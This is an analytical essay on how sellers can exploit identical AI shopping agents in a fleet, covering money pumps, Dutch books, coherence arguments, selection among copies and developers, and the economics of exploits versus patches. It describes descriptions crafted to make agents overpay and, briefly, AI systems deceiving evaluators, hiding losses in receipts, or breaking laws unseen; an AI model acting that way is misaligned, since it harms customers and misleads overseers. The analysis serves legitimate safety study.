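# Central patching of identical AI agents, and who or what changes when they are exploited

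## Identical agents, exploits, and the argument that exploitation makes AI coherent

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions such as searching websites, filling in forms and spending money. Companies are now rolling out shopping agents to hundreds of millions of consumers (Affonso, 2026, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*). Customers of the same company mostly get the same agent, run by the same model, so a trick that works on one customer's agent will probably work on another's. The company that makes the agent can also change every copy at once.

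Both facts bear on an old argument in AI theory. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, held that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose money to anyone who notices the inconsistency. They reasoned that capable systems will not keep losing money this way, and so will end up with consistent preferences. In the simplest version of the argument, the agent reforms itself after a loss, but when a commercial agent exists in a million copies, somebody else reforms it.

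### A shopping agent with a million copies

Suppose a company runs a shopping agent for a million customers. Each customer has one running instance, called a copy, and the company's fleet is all the copies it can update. A headphone seller discovers that a certain phrase in a product description makes the agent overpay by a dollar. Because the phrase works every time, the seller has an exploit, a repeatable way for someone to gain by making an agent lose something. Few customers would miss the dollar, but if every copy buys headphones from the seller once, the seller makes an extra million dollars.

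The company can respond with a patch, meaning any change it makes to stop the exploit, and it only has to make that change once for the whole fleet. It might retrain the model, add a line to the agent's instructions, or have the surrounding software compare prices before each payment.

A monoculture is a population of systems similar enough to share the same weaknesses. The word comes from farming, and a 2003 report applied it to the dominance of Microsoft's software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents. The paper lists six ways a group of agents under one organisation's control can fail. One is "monoculture collapse", which can happen because agents that run similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

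*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the mistakes that agents made on sets of 50 forecasting questions. Mistakes correlated at 0.68 between agents running the same model and at 0.40 between agents running different ones. Ten same-model agents carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and when they traded together in a market they did no better than one agent alone (67.6 against 70.2 percent accuracy). By the usual formula, *N* forecasters whose errors correlate at *ρ* are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. This levels off at 1/*ρ* as *N* grows, so a million such copies would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. A seller who wants one trick to work everywhere is looking for shared mistakes like these, although a forecasting mistake is not itself an exploit.

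Shopping experiments also provide evidence, though the models tested have since been replaced by their makers. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed agents eight products in a grid. They gave a second AI system sales data on the competition and had it rewrite one product's description. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Not every such rewrite is an exploit, because a seller can gain share without the buyer getting a worse purchase. In Affonso's simulation, however, consumers are harmed. Platforms learn to exploit agents' known biases through product rankings while sellers learn to do so through descriptions, with no agreement between them, and consumers lose more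 than twice what they would if the two strategies worked independently.

In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues also switched from the preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, and the agent's bias towards products in the bottom row became a bias towards the top row. The developer's update would have changed the choices of any shopping agent that adopted it.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

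The headphone seller relies on a quirk in how the agent reads. Omohundro and Yudkowsky were concerned with a narrower class of exploits, those that need only the agent's own preferences. In the standard example, those preferences form a circle. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts page written primarily by the researcher Katja Grace, describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers.

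1. A trader offers a quince for the apple and a cent. The agent prefers quinces to apples, so it accepts.
2. The trader offers a pear for the quince and a cent. The agent accepts again.
3. The trader offers the apple back for the pear and a cent. The agent accepts, and is where it began, three cents poorer.

This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. The trader can repeat the series indefinitely. No set of scores could describe this agent's preferences, because the apple would have to score higher than the pear, the pear higher than the quince, and the quince higher than the apple. Running the pump once on every copy in the fleet yields $30,000, and no customer loses more than three cents.

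Economists worry about circular preferences in systems that act for other people because the money at risk belongs to the customers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a trader could use a model's circular choices to drain money from its principal, the person it acts for. To look for such circles, they had twelve models choose among investments that differed in return and risk, and found that the models ranked them almost perfectly consistently. However, moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly a model favoured one of the others, which could tip the choice when the model was close to indifferent. On this evidence, a trader would do better to rearrange the menu than to look for circular preferences.

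An agent with inconsistent probabilities can be exploited in a similar way. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and the chance of no rain at 60 percent. A bookmaker can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The agent spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

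Current models do make inconsistent forecasts of this sort. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely it was that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. In one especially bad set of answers, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000 and a small rise 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 to the stock doing one or the other. A bettor could buy separate $1 tickets on the fall and the rise for a total of 78.33 cents, sell a $1 ticket covering both for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever the stock did.

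Andrews and Sarkar turn this into a general measure, the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar of tickets. If *pᵢ* is the stated probability of event *i*, *bᵢ* the bettor's stake on it, and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 when event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 when it does not, the measure is

max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*) ],

where the stakes, ignoring their signs, add up to at most one. In the example that comes to 1.1 cents, since the bettor handles three tickets. The same number tells how far the forecasts are from consistency: shifting each of the three probabilities by 0.011 in the right direction would repair them.

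Across the 15 models, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody can place these bets, so the figures measure inconsistency, not losses. Another finding may matter more for a fleet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times, 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs, so a bettor who found an inconsistency in one session could expect to find it again in the next.

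### From sure losses to expected utility

The theory behind the argument is expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under uncertainty. A bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility works the same way, with two changes. Utilities, numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, take the place of pounds, and the agent's own degrees of belief take the place of the coin's odds. Mathematicians have proved that an agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility provided that its preferences satisfy four axioms:

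- Completeness. Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity. If it likes apples at least as much as pears, and pears at least as much as quinces, it likes apples at least as much as quinces.
- Continuity. Given a best, a middling and a worst option, it will give up the middling one for a gamble between the other two if the odds of the best are good enough, and will keep it if they are bad enough.
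- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a ticket with some chance of A to the same ticket with B in A's place.

An agent whose preferences and probabilities fit together in this way is coherent. The fruit agent violates transitivity. It is harder to picture how violating independence leads to a loss, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) illustrates this with a switch. Most people would take a certain $1 million over a 90 percent chance of $5 million, yet would take a 45 percent chance of $5 million over a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one preceded by a coin flip. So a trader sets a switch to "$1 million" and announces a coin flip to decide whether the game happens. A person with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch to "$5 million". If the game goes ahead after the flip, the same person pays another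 penny to move it back.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, applies the argument to AI. Adversaries profit from finding an agent's irrationalities, so markets push agents towards rational behaviour, and in Omohundro's view natural selection does the same. But both create pressure to fix only the faults that some competitor is exploiting now. He argued that a self-improving AI would also examine its own design for every possible vulnerability and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. In the limit, it would become the rational agent of economics.

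Yudkowsky's version of the argument does not depend on self-improvement. His Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes an agent that spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up in the city where it began. The agent might notice the waste, training might penalise it, or the programmers might decide they don't want their AI to pay for circular taxi rides. Any optimisation that is strong and general enough should remove the habit, because staying put is an easy alternative to find. Yudkowsky concludes only that people should not expect to predict a harmful inconsistency in a highly optimised agent, since the optimisation could also have found any that they can easily spot. He allows exceptions for an inconsistency that does the agent no harm and for a kind of optimisation that happens to overlook one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further and denies that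 any theorem supports the step from avoiding sure losses to maximising expected utility.

A forum post, *Agency and Coherence*, adds competition to the argument. It imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes. Most of the replicators undo their own work, but the few coherent ones do better and multiply. Once the coherent ones are numerous, they start to hunt the others, which makes the world much more dangerous for incoherent replicators. This process requires variation within the population, which a fleet of identical copies lacks.

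### What has to hold before a loss changes anything

Coherence arguments establish, at most, that an incoherent agent stands to lose something, not that it will change as a result. AI Impacts lists four conditions for the agent to change, leaving aside outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. The prospect of loss must move the agent towards coherence, rather than lead it to conclude that losing the money was fine because every swap was good. The agent must also be able to alter its own preferences.

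One copy of the shopping agent would struggle with each of these. It loses only three cents, and it sees one customer's trades, perhaps from only one session. It can't detect an inconsistency between sessions from within one of them. (Andrews and Sarkar found that nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence disappeared when they asked all fourteen questions about a stock at once.) Even if the copy worked out what was happening, it ordinarily couldn't retrain the model it runs on.

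AI Impacts adds in passing that something similar might apply if an outside party with power over the agent, such as its creator, met the conditions instead. The fleet's developer looks much better placed to meet them than a copy does. If the developer keeps records, it can see the same circle a million times over. The loss is $30,000 a lap, although it falls on the customers, and the developer has the power over the model that a copy lacks.

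The creator's motivation is the doubtful part of the argument. AI Impacts notes that a creator already has a reason to change an agent whose preferences differ from the creator's, and that it is less clear whether coherence adds anything to that reason. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives an example in which you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI, which values red balls more on Tuesdays, buys you one for $15 on a Tuesday. The AI's preferences are coherent, but you would still want to change them. A developer may also know that its agent's preferences are circular and leave them that way because nobody has complained.

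In the same essay, Grace names three routes by which the pressure could work: the agent reforms itself, the process that produces the agent makes it more coherent, or coherent agents win in competition. She works through self-reform and expects the other two to be similar, but says she has not thought them through. The production process, the most relevant route for commercial agents, is therefore left largely unexamined. She also does not claim to know how strong these forces are. Humans still make the incoherent choices in the million-dollar gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on them cannot have been overwhelming.

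### Is full immunity worth its cost?

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the most careful reconstruction of the whole argument. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) asks why anyone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems roughly as capable as humans across the board, to be unexploitable. In his reconstruction, the reason is that a great deal of work will go into making AGI competent, and exploitable preferences get in the way of competence. Human developers do some of this work by improving techniques and training particular systems. Selection also contributes, as people and markets keep, deploy and build on the more capable systems and drop the rest. AI itself can help by generating training data or discovering better training methods for other AI. Bales sets aside self-modification, which was central for Omohundro, because he finds it unclear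 whether AI systems will modify themselves at all. His reconstruction therefore doesn't rely on the exploited agent to do any of the work.

Bales thinks the argument fails, and at more than one point. There is no money pump against an agent that violates continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1 percent risk, or a 0.1 percent risk, and so on without end. That may be odd, but it is not a sure loss. He also objects that "acts as if it maximises expected utility" excludes no behaviour whatever. The fruit agent could be one that wants a quince at noon, a pear at one o'clock and an apple at two, and is happy to pay for the sequence. Without some knowledge of what a system is likely to want, the claim predicts nothing. (This would be small comfort to the customer, who is out three cents under either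 description.)

His doubts about immunity itself matter most for a fleet. He begins with company boards. Alice, Bob and Carol sit on one and decide by majority vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Alice and Carol outvote Bob, so the board prefers X to Y. It also prefers Y to Z, because Alice and Bob do, and Z to X, because Bob and Carol do. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board's form a cycle, like the fruit agent's. Companies face harsh competition, yet many have kept majority voting. Bales infers that being exploitable in this sense either does them little harm in practice or brings benefits that outweigh the harm.

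He gives reasons to expect the same of AI. Immunity to an exploit that nobody will ever attempt is useless, and an attempt is likely only if other agents know about the flawed preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means to do so. An agent that satisfied every axiom could still lose money to fraudsters who feed it false information or investors who know the market better, since neither needs a victim with circular preferences. The effort spent on satisfying the axioms could instead go into, say, understanding finance better. Choosing by expected utility over a detailed picture of the world takes more computation than any real system has, and even a rough approximation uses some. And when an AI with circular preferences builds its own successor, removing the circularity means giving the successor a preference that the builder does not share.

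Bales also suggests, more tentatively, that more intelligent agents might be more exploitable, since finer-grained preferences are harder to keep consistent. Andrews and Sarkar's evidence points the other way, at least for stock forecasts, where more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Bales accepts a weaker claim, that exploitation will push AI systems closer to coherence than they would otherwise have come, mainly in situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where someone is likely to exploit them. That seems right. The conditions that Bales sets for a likely attack are easy to meet in a fleet, because any seller can open an account, experiment on one copy in private, and then use what works on all the others. Immunity to exploitation is therefore worth more to a fleet than to a single system whose preferences few people know. But a developer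 that can patch every copy after the first complaint has less need to make them immune in advance.

The patch need not change the preferences, either. Suppose the developer of the shopping agent learns about the fruit trader. It could retrain the model to remove the preference for quinces over apples. Or it could leave all three preferences as they are, have the payment software refuse to buy back anything the customer has just traded away, and add circular offers to its pre-release tests. Both changes stop the trader's exploit, but only the first makes the copies more coherent. When one party can change every copy, does exploitation change the agents' preferences or that party's conduct?

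## Identify what selection can act on: copies, versions or developers

A population of agents can become harder to exploit even if no single agent changes, because customers can drop the agents that lose money and keep the rest. Omohundro and Bales both expected selection to push AI in this direction. But selection only works on agents that differ, so it can't act among a million identical copies of one shopping agent.

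### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection:

- Variation. Individuals in the population differ in their traits.
- Inheritance. Individuals resemble the ones they descend from.
- Differences in success. Individuals with some traits survive and multiply more than individuals with others.

The conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to products, ideas or software. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they will apply to AI agents. He expects agents to vary because users will adapt them to their own tasks, and each generation to resemble the last because developers will build new agents out of old ones. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals will then copy whichever agents work best. Hendrycks expects the most widely copied agents to be selfish, meaning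 that they spread at the expense of humans, intentionally or not. One of his examples is an agent whose owner tells it not to get caught breaking the law. It has more options than an agent that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better and spread further.

Hendrycks predicts selfishness and Omohundro predicted coherence, but both rely on competition to sort agents by their traits. What competition can sort depends on whether we count copies, versions of the agent, or developers as the individuals.

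Copies don't vary, so they fail the first condition. Inheritance is nearly perfect, since every new customer gets the same agent as the last one. Success can differ too, because a customer who notices the overpriced headphones may cancel. But the cancelled copy was exactly as easy to exploit as the ones that remain, so the fleet is no harder to exploit than before. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection for a similar reason. Some viruses spread more than others, but nothing supplies new variants.

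Versions of the agent differ, and each inherits most of its design from the one before, but selection also requires versions to compete. If version 5 simply overwrites version 4 on every copy, the two never competed. Versions compete when several candidates exist at once and the developer keeps some of them, and most of that happens before release. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-5 came about because humans decided what to develop, approve and release, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

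Developers can meet all three conditions. They test and update their agents in different ways, they keep many of the same people, tools and habits from year to year, and they win or lose customers. Such competition can make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where passengers care about crashes and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But few shoppers would change companies over three cents. Inheritance is also untidy among developers, because companies borrow from their rivals. If a rival copies a patch within a week, for example, the company that invented it has only that week to win customers with it. The more freely improvements cross from one lineage to another, the less natural selection can do.

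### Separating selection from updates

The Price equation, named after the theorist George Price, divides a change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to individuals (or their descendants) becoming different. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

*z̄*(next) − *z̄*(now) = Cov(*f* / *f̄*, *z*) + Σₙ *sₙ*(*z′ₙ* − *zₙ*)

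Here *z* is any measurable trait, and *z̄* is its average over all copies. For a shopping agent, let *z* be exploitability, the share of its spending that it loses to exploits. The fitness *f* of a type is the number of copies it has in the next period for each copy it has now, and *f̄* is the average fitness.

The covariance term measures the effect of selection. It is negative when the more exploitable types multiply less than the others, which lowers the average. The sum is the transmission term. It adds up the change in each type *n*'s trait, from *zₙ* now to *z′ₙ* in the next period, weighted by *sₙ*, the type's share of the population after selection. In biology this term mostly reflects mutation, while in a fleet it reflects the developer's updates.

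The equation is true by definition. The new average is the sum of *sₙz′ₙ* over all types, and subtracting the old average and rearranging gives the two terms. The equation can therefore describe software as well as animals, but it can't be used to predict anything without values for the fitnesses and the changes.

Identical copies all have the same value of *z*, so the covariance term is zero no matter how many copies their owners switch off, or why. The equation reduces to *z′* − *z*, and the whole change in the fleet is the change that the developer made.

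Harris derives a related result by treating fitness itself as the trait. If offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness rises in each period by Var(*f*) / *f̄*, which is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Average fitness therefore can't rise without variance, and even with plenty of variance it can't exceed the fitness of the best type already in the population.

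In an invented example, developer X has 600 copies in use and developer Y has 400. X's agent loses 2 percent of its spending to exploits and Y's loses 1 percent. Customers hear about this and switch from X to Y until each developer has 500 copies in use. X then releases a patch.

| | X: copies | X: exploitability | Y: copies | Y: exploitability | Average exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
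| At the start | 600 | 0.02 | 400 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| After customers move | 500 | 0.02 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| After X's patch | 500 | 0.005 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |

X's fitness is 500/600, Y's is 500/400, and the average is 1. The covariance is therefore

0.6 × (5/6) × 0.02 + 0.4 × (5/4) × 0.01 − 0.016 = −0.001,

and the transmission term, in which only X's agent changes, is

0.5 × (0.005 − 0.02) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.0075.

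The patch lowered the average seven and a half times as much as the customers' switching did. That ratio depends on the invented numbers, but selection could not have lowered the average below 0.01 even if all of X's customers had left, because no agent on the market was better than Y's. X's patch brought the average below that limit. It also left the hundred customers who had moved to Y with the more exploitable of the two agents.

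Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find the same contrast in a mathematical model of evolution. Each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which pays off in any generation, and the population grows fastest if it chooses each action as often as that action pays off. Lo and Zhao changed the environment so that the first action paid off 60 percent of the time instead of 40. One individual in 10,000 already behaved in the new best way. Selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99 percent of the resulting shortfall in growth. When the other individuals could also learn, closing a tenth of the gap between their behavior and the best behavior in each generation and passing on what they had learned, it took 22 generations. When they could try a random improvement before learning, it took about six.

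The model leaves out mutation, so selection alone would never have produced the best behaviour if nobody had started with it. Learning also weakened selection over time, because the two groups became more alike and neither could outgrow the other by much. X's patch has a similar effect on the market, because a customer who would have left over the difference between 0.02 and 0.01 no longer has that reason to leave. Selection can be slow even when a population starts with plenty of variety. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), another model of competing AI types, the mix does not change immediately when conditions do.

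### One patch at two levels

Biologists have long argued about whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. The Price equation can describe selection at several levels at once. In the example, the individuals were two fleets, and the transmission term measured how much X's fleet changed on average. The equation also applies inside X's fleet, with copies as the individuals.

Suppose X first tries the new version on 50 of its 500 copies, which lowers the fleet's average from 0.02 to 0.0185. The trial goes well, so X replaces the old version everywhere and the average drops to 0.005. Counted copy by copy, the new version has multiplied tenfold since the trial and the old one has died out. The equation now assigns 0.0135 of the improvement to selection and only 0.0015 to transmission. If X had patched all the copies on the same day, the full 0.015 would have counted as transmission.

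Whether a patch counts as selection depends on how the developer rolled it out and on whether an updated copy is the old copy altered or a new copy in its place. Customers end up with the same agent either way, so calling the patch selection adds very little information. It is more useful to know who chose the new version and what criteria they used to compare it with others.

A fleet forms a unit because the developer keeps its copies alike. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside structures and cultural practices can create inherited differences in success at a higher level without the lower-level individuals first evolving them. Rainey discusses partnerships between humans and AI, but a company's release system does something comparable when it makes a million copies improve or deteriorate together.

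Competition between fleets can then favour only what lasts from one release to the next. Y's lower exploitability lasted only until X released a patch, so it was a poor target for selection. X's ability to find problems and ship fixes may last for years. If customers do reward developers whose agents lose less money, over the long run they will tend to reward this update process. A developer with a worse agent but a better process could then do better than its competitor. None of this requires the agents' preferences to become more consistent.

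### What makes copies differ again

Real fleets are less uniform than the example. Customers give their agents different instructions, and the agents store different memories of past purchases. Some business customers fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, and developers run trial releases that give some customers a new version before others. Hendrycks's agents, each with its own goals and limits, differ mostly in ways that customers control.

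These differences make selection possible again only if they affect how easily an agent can be exploited and later copies inherit them. One customer may tell the agent to buy only from three named shops, which protects it from the headphone seller. New customers won't start with that instruction unless somebody shares it or the developer makes it the default. A stored note that a certain seller overcharges is no use to anyone else and disappears when the customer closes the account. A fine-tuned model lasts longer, and a company can give it to all its staff, but the company may have to repeat the fine-tuning when the developer retires the underlying model. Trial releases satisfy Lewontin's conditions best, and the developer decides which of the trial versions survives.

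The agents in a fleet can also differ in many ways without differing in how exploitable they are. In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, a debate speech about computers that run the same operating system, the security expert Dan Geer (2004) argued that machines need not be identical to form a monoculture. Similarly, a million shopping agents could each have different memories and all fall for the same phrase. They would be equally exploitable, so the covariance would still be zero.

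Much of the variation is in instructions and memories, so looking for selection only in the model would be a mistake. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, recommend that risk assessments cover whether the system around a model can evolve. For exploits, this means checking whether anything a copy picks up in use can reach other copies. For example, if the developer trains the next model on customers' purchase histories, what one copy learned can spread to all of them, but it will spread through an update.

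### When the developer does the selecting

One objection to separating selection so sharply from the developer's decisions is that a developer who discards the versions that lose money and keeps the others is also selecting. Geer defended this view in the same speech. His opponent had objected on earlier occasions that virus writers have intentions and natural mutation does not. "Selection based on intention is like any other selection," Geer replied, and intention merely speeds it up. On that view, a developer who keeps unexploited versions selects for coherence just as a market would, only faster.

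Boudry and Friederich accept half of this. They agree that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so breeding can meet them as well as natural selection can. But the breeder's wishes decide which traits result. Breeders have made many dogs meek and a few vicious, so knowing that selection took place doesn't tell you which to expect. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting traits, and they seem right. The same reply works against a prediction that selection will produce coherence.

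To see how much of the objection survives, suppose the developer of the shopping agent is testing four candidate versions against the fruit trader:

- Version A has consistent preferences, thanks to retraining.
- Version B still has circular preferences, but its payment software refuses to reverse a recent trade.
- Versions C and D have circular preferences and no such protection.

The trader takes money from C and D, so the developer rejects them. This raises the share of coherent candidates from one in four to one in two. The developer looked only at losses, but a coherent agent cannot fall for a money pump, so the coherent candidate was never at risk of rejection. The objection is correct to that extent, since selecting on one trait can also make another more common.

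But the developer has to choose one version for the whole fleet, and A and B are tied on the trader test. The choice will therefore depend on something else, such as cost, speed or how well each version finds headphones. If retraining made A slightly worse at its job, the developer will release B, and every copy will keep its circular preferences. In the next round, B's payment rule is part of the software that all candidates use, so they all pass the trader test whatever their preferences, and the covariance between coherence and survival falls to zero.

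The push towards coherence would be dependable only if the developer compared versions on coherence itself, for instance with Andrews and Sarkar's measure of guaranteed profit. Otherwise, any improvement in coherence is a side effect of selecting for something else, which can also make coherence worse. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about such side effects in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Commercial fleets fit the breeder scenario, but breeders can also get traits they did not want. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers could select plants and animals safely because the traits they chose did not affect the farmers' control over reproduction, whereas selecting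 AI systems for higher benchmark scores may make them harder to control.

Breeders are also limited by what they can compare. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, expect increasingly complex systems to be evaluated by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to test for. A developer that watches only behaviour cannot tell A from B until someone finds a way round the payment rule. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) treats human researchers as the environment that selects AI designs, through their intuitions, their choice of benchmarks and peer review. Benchmark scores give these researchers no reason to reject a design over a weakness that the benchmarks do not measure.

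In some cases the criterion rewards the wrong thing. Harris models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which ones get computing power. If deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's success on top of its real ability, selection increases both deception and ability, so Harris suggests relying on objective measures where possible. A developer that ranks versions of the shopping agent by the number of complaints has a mild form of this problem, because a version can reduce complaints by losing less money or by writing receipts that make the losses harder to notice.

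Competition between developers might correct such mistakes, but probably slowly. Lo and Zhao also examined a population whose learning and search aim at the wrong target. More search only brought the learners to that target sooner. Selection still corrected the population eventually, because some individuals had kept the right behaviour and grew faster than the learners. The speed of correction depended on how much the error slowed growth. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose the first action 60 percent of the time and the faulty evaluation rewards 55 percent. By their formula, selection then works about sixteen times more slowly than against individuals stuck at 40 percent. A developer whose tests are nearly right could therefore keep a small flaw in its agent for a long time before losing many customers over it.

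## Compare what an exploit and its patch are worth

A developer may leave a small flaw in its agent because it missed the flaw, or because it calculated that a repair would cost more than the flaw does. The headphone seller can do a similar calculation before paying to search for tricks. Comparing the two calculations shows when a large fleet favours the seller, when it favours the developer, and when its size makes no difference.

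### What each side stands to gain

Let *N* be the number of copies in the fleet and *g* the amount that the exploiter gains from each copy per day. *W* is the exposure window, the number of days from the first use of the exploit until the patch reaches a copy. Finding the exploit and getting it to work costs *S*, once. The exploit then earns

*N·g·W* − *S*.

If the seller gains 20 cents a day from each of a million copies and the patch arrives after ten days, the seller makes $2 million, minus the cost of searching for the exploit.

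The patch saves money only from the day it arrives. Let *l* be what each copy's owner loses per day, and *H* the number of days that customers would otherwise have gone on using the flawed version. Designing, testing and releasing the patch costs a fixed amount *F*, however many copies there are. The patch may also cause a regression, meaning that something which worked before the update works worse after it. If that costs *r* per copy, the patch is worth

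*N·l·H* − *F* − *N·r*.

In a money pump, *l* equals *g* because every cent the agent loses goes to the trader. In other exploits, the victim can lose more than the exploiter gains, as when a seller makes $5 by getting an agent to buy headphones that the customer throws away. *H* also depends on the developer's plans, since a patch for a model that will be retired next month can prevent at most a month of losses.

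Before costs, the ratio of the patch's value to the exploit's is

*N·l·H* / *N·g·W* = *l·H* / *g·W*,

and *N* drops out. With equal daily gains and losses, a window of ten days and a year of remaining use, the patch is worth 36.5 times as much as the exploit, whether the fleet has a thousand copies or ten million. A million copies multiply the seller's takings by a million, but they multiply the savings from the patch by the same number.

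Fleet size matters again once fixed costs are included. The exploit is worth looking for only if the fleet size *N* is larger than *S* / (*g·W*), so a seller whose search is expensive needs a large fleet to exploit.

### Why attackers go where the users are

Security researchers use nearly the same formula. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. They point out that attacking a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so financially motivated attackers concentrate on popular software even though it is also the best defended. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*,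 likewise explain that taking a program apart, building an exploit and checking it takes about the same work however many people use the program.

Records of real attacks fit this account. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) cites a worldwide record of fewer than twenty zero-days, flaws that attackers knew about before the vendor could fix them. Two of these accounted for two million attacks, and the rest were negligible by comparison. In the years before that paper, exploit kits, ready-made packages that criminals sell to one another, drove millions of attacks with only three or four exploits each. Attackers used the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale. If exploits were cheap to develop, attackers would have less reason to keep old ones for so long.

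Attackers also seem to weigh difficulty against reward. According to *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), vulnerabilities of medium difficulty made up 63 percent of those in exploit kits but only 25 percent of those in a general archive of exploits. Most of the medium-difficulty vulnerabilities in the kits had a high impact. When a vulnerability was easy to exploit, impact made no clear difference.

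All this evidence comes from ordinary software, and high impact is not the same as many users. But the reasoning also applies to agents, perhaps more strongly, because testing a phrase on one copy takes the same effort whether there are a thousand other copies or a million.

### When the developer gains by patching

So far the formula has counted everyone's losses, but the customers pay for the headphones. Let *s* be the developer's share, the fraction of the losses that the developer itself bears through refunds, lost subscriptions, and whatever laws and contracts make it pay. The developer's benefit from patching is *s·N·l·H*, and its costs are *F* + *N·r*. Dividing both by *N* gives the condition for the developer to gain:

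*s·l·H* > *r* + *F*/*N*.

In a large fleet, *F*/*N* is close to zero because the engineers' wages are divided among a million customers. The decision then depends on the developer's share of the losses and the cost of the regression.

The condition assumes that the developer bears the whole cost of the regression but only part of the losses. That is plausible, since a customer whose agent refuses a good purchase will notice and complain, while one who overpays by 20 cents probably won't. If the developer instead bore the same share *s* of both, the condition would become *s*(*l·H* − *r*) > *F*/*N*. Then, however small that share, a developer with enough copies would gain from any patch that left customers better off on balance. In a large fleet, a small share therefore does the most harm when customers punish regressions more reliably than losses.

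### A loss rate from the Dutch book experiments

The Dutch book measurements by Andrews and Sarkar provide a number to try in the formula. They sampled 100 stock-days, each a stock on one date in the second half of 2025. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges combine into 14 events to ask about, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

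They computed the bettor's largest guaranteed profit with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Here the bettor must make at least that profit in each of the four ranges, and the total stake is capped. A computer can solve a problem this small in a fraction of a second, without anyone knowing what the stock did next. The search cost *S* of such an exploit would be little more than the price of asking fourteen questions, and the developer could run the same check for the same price.

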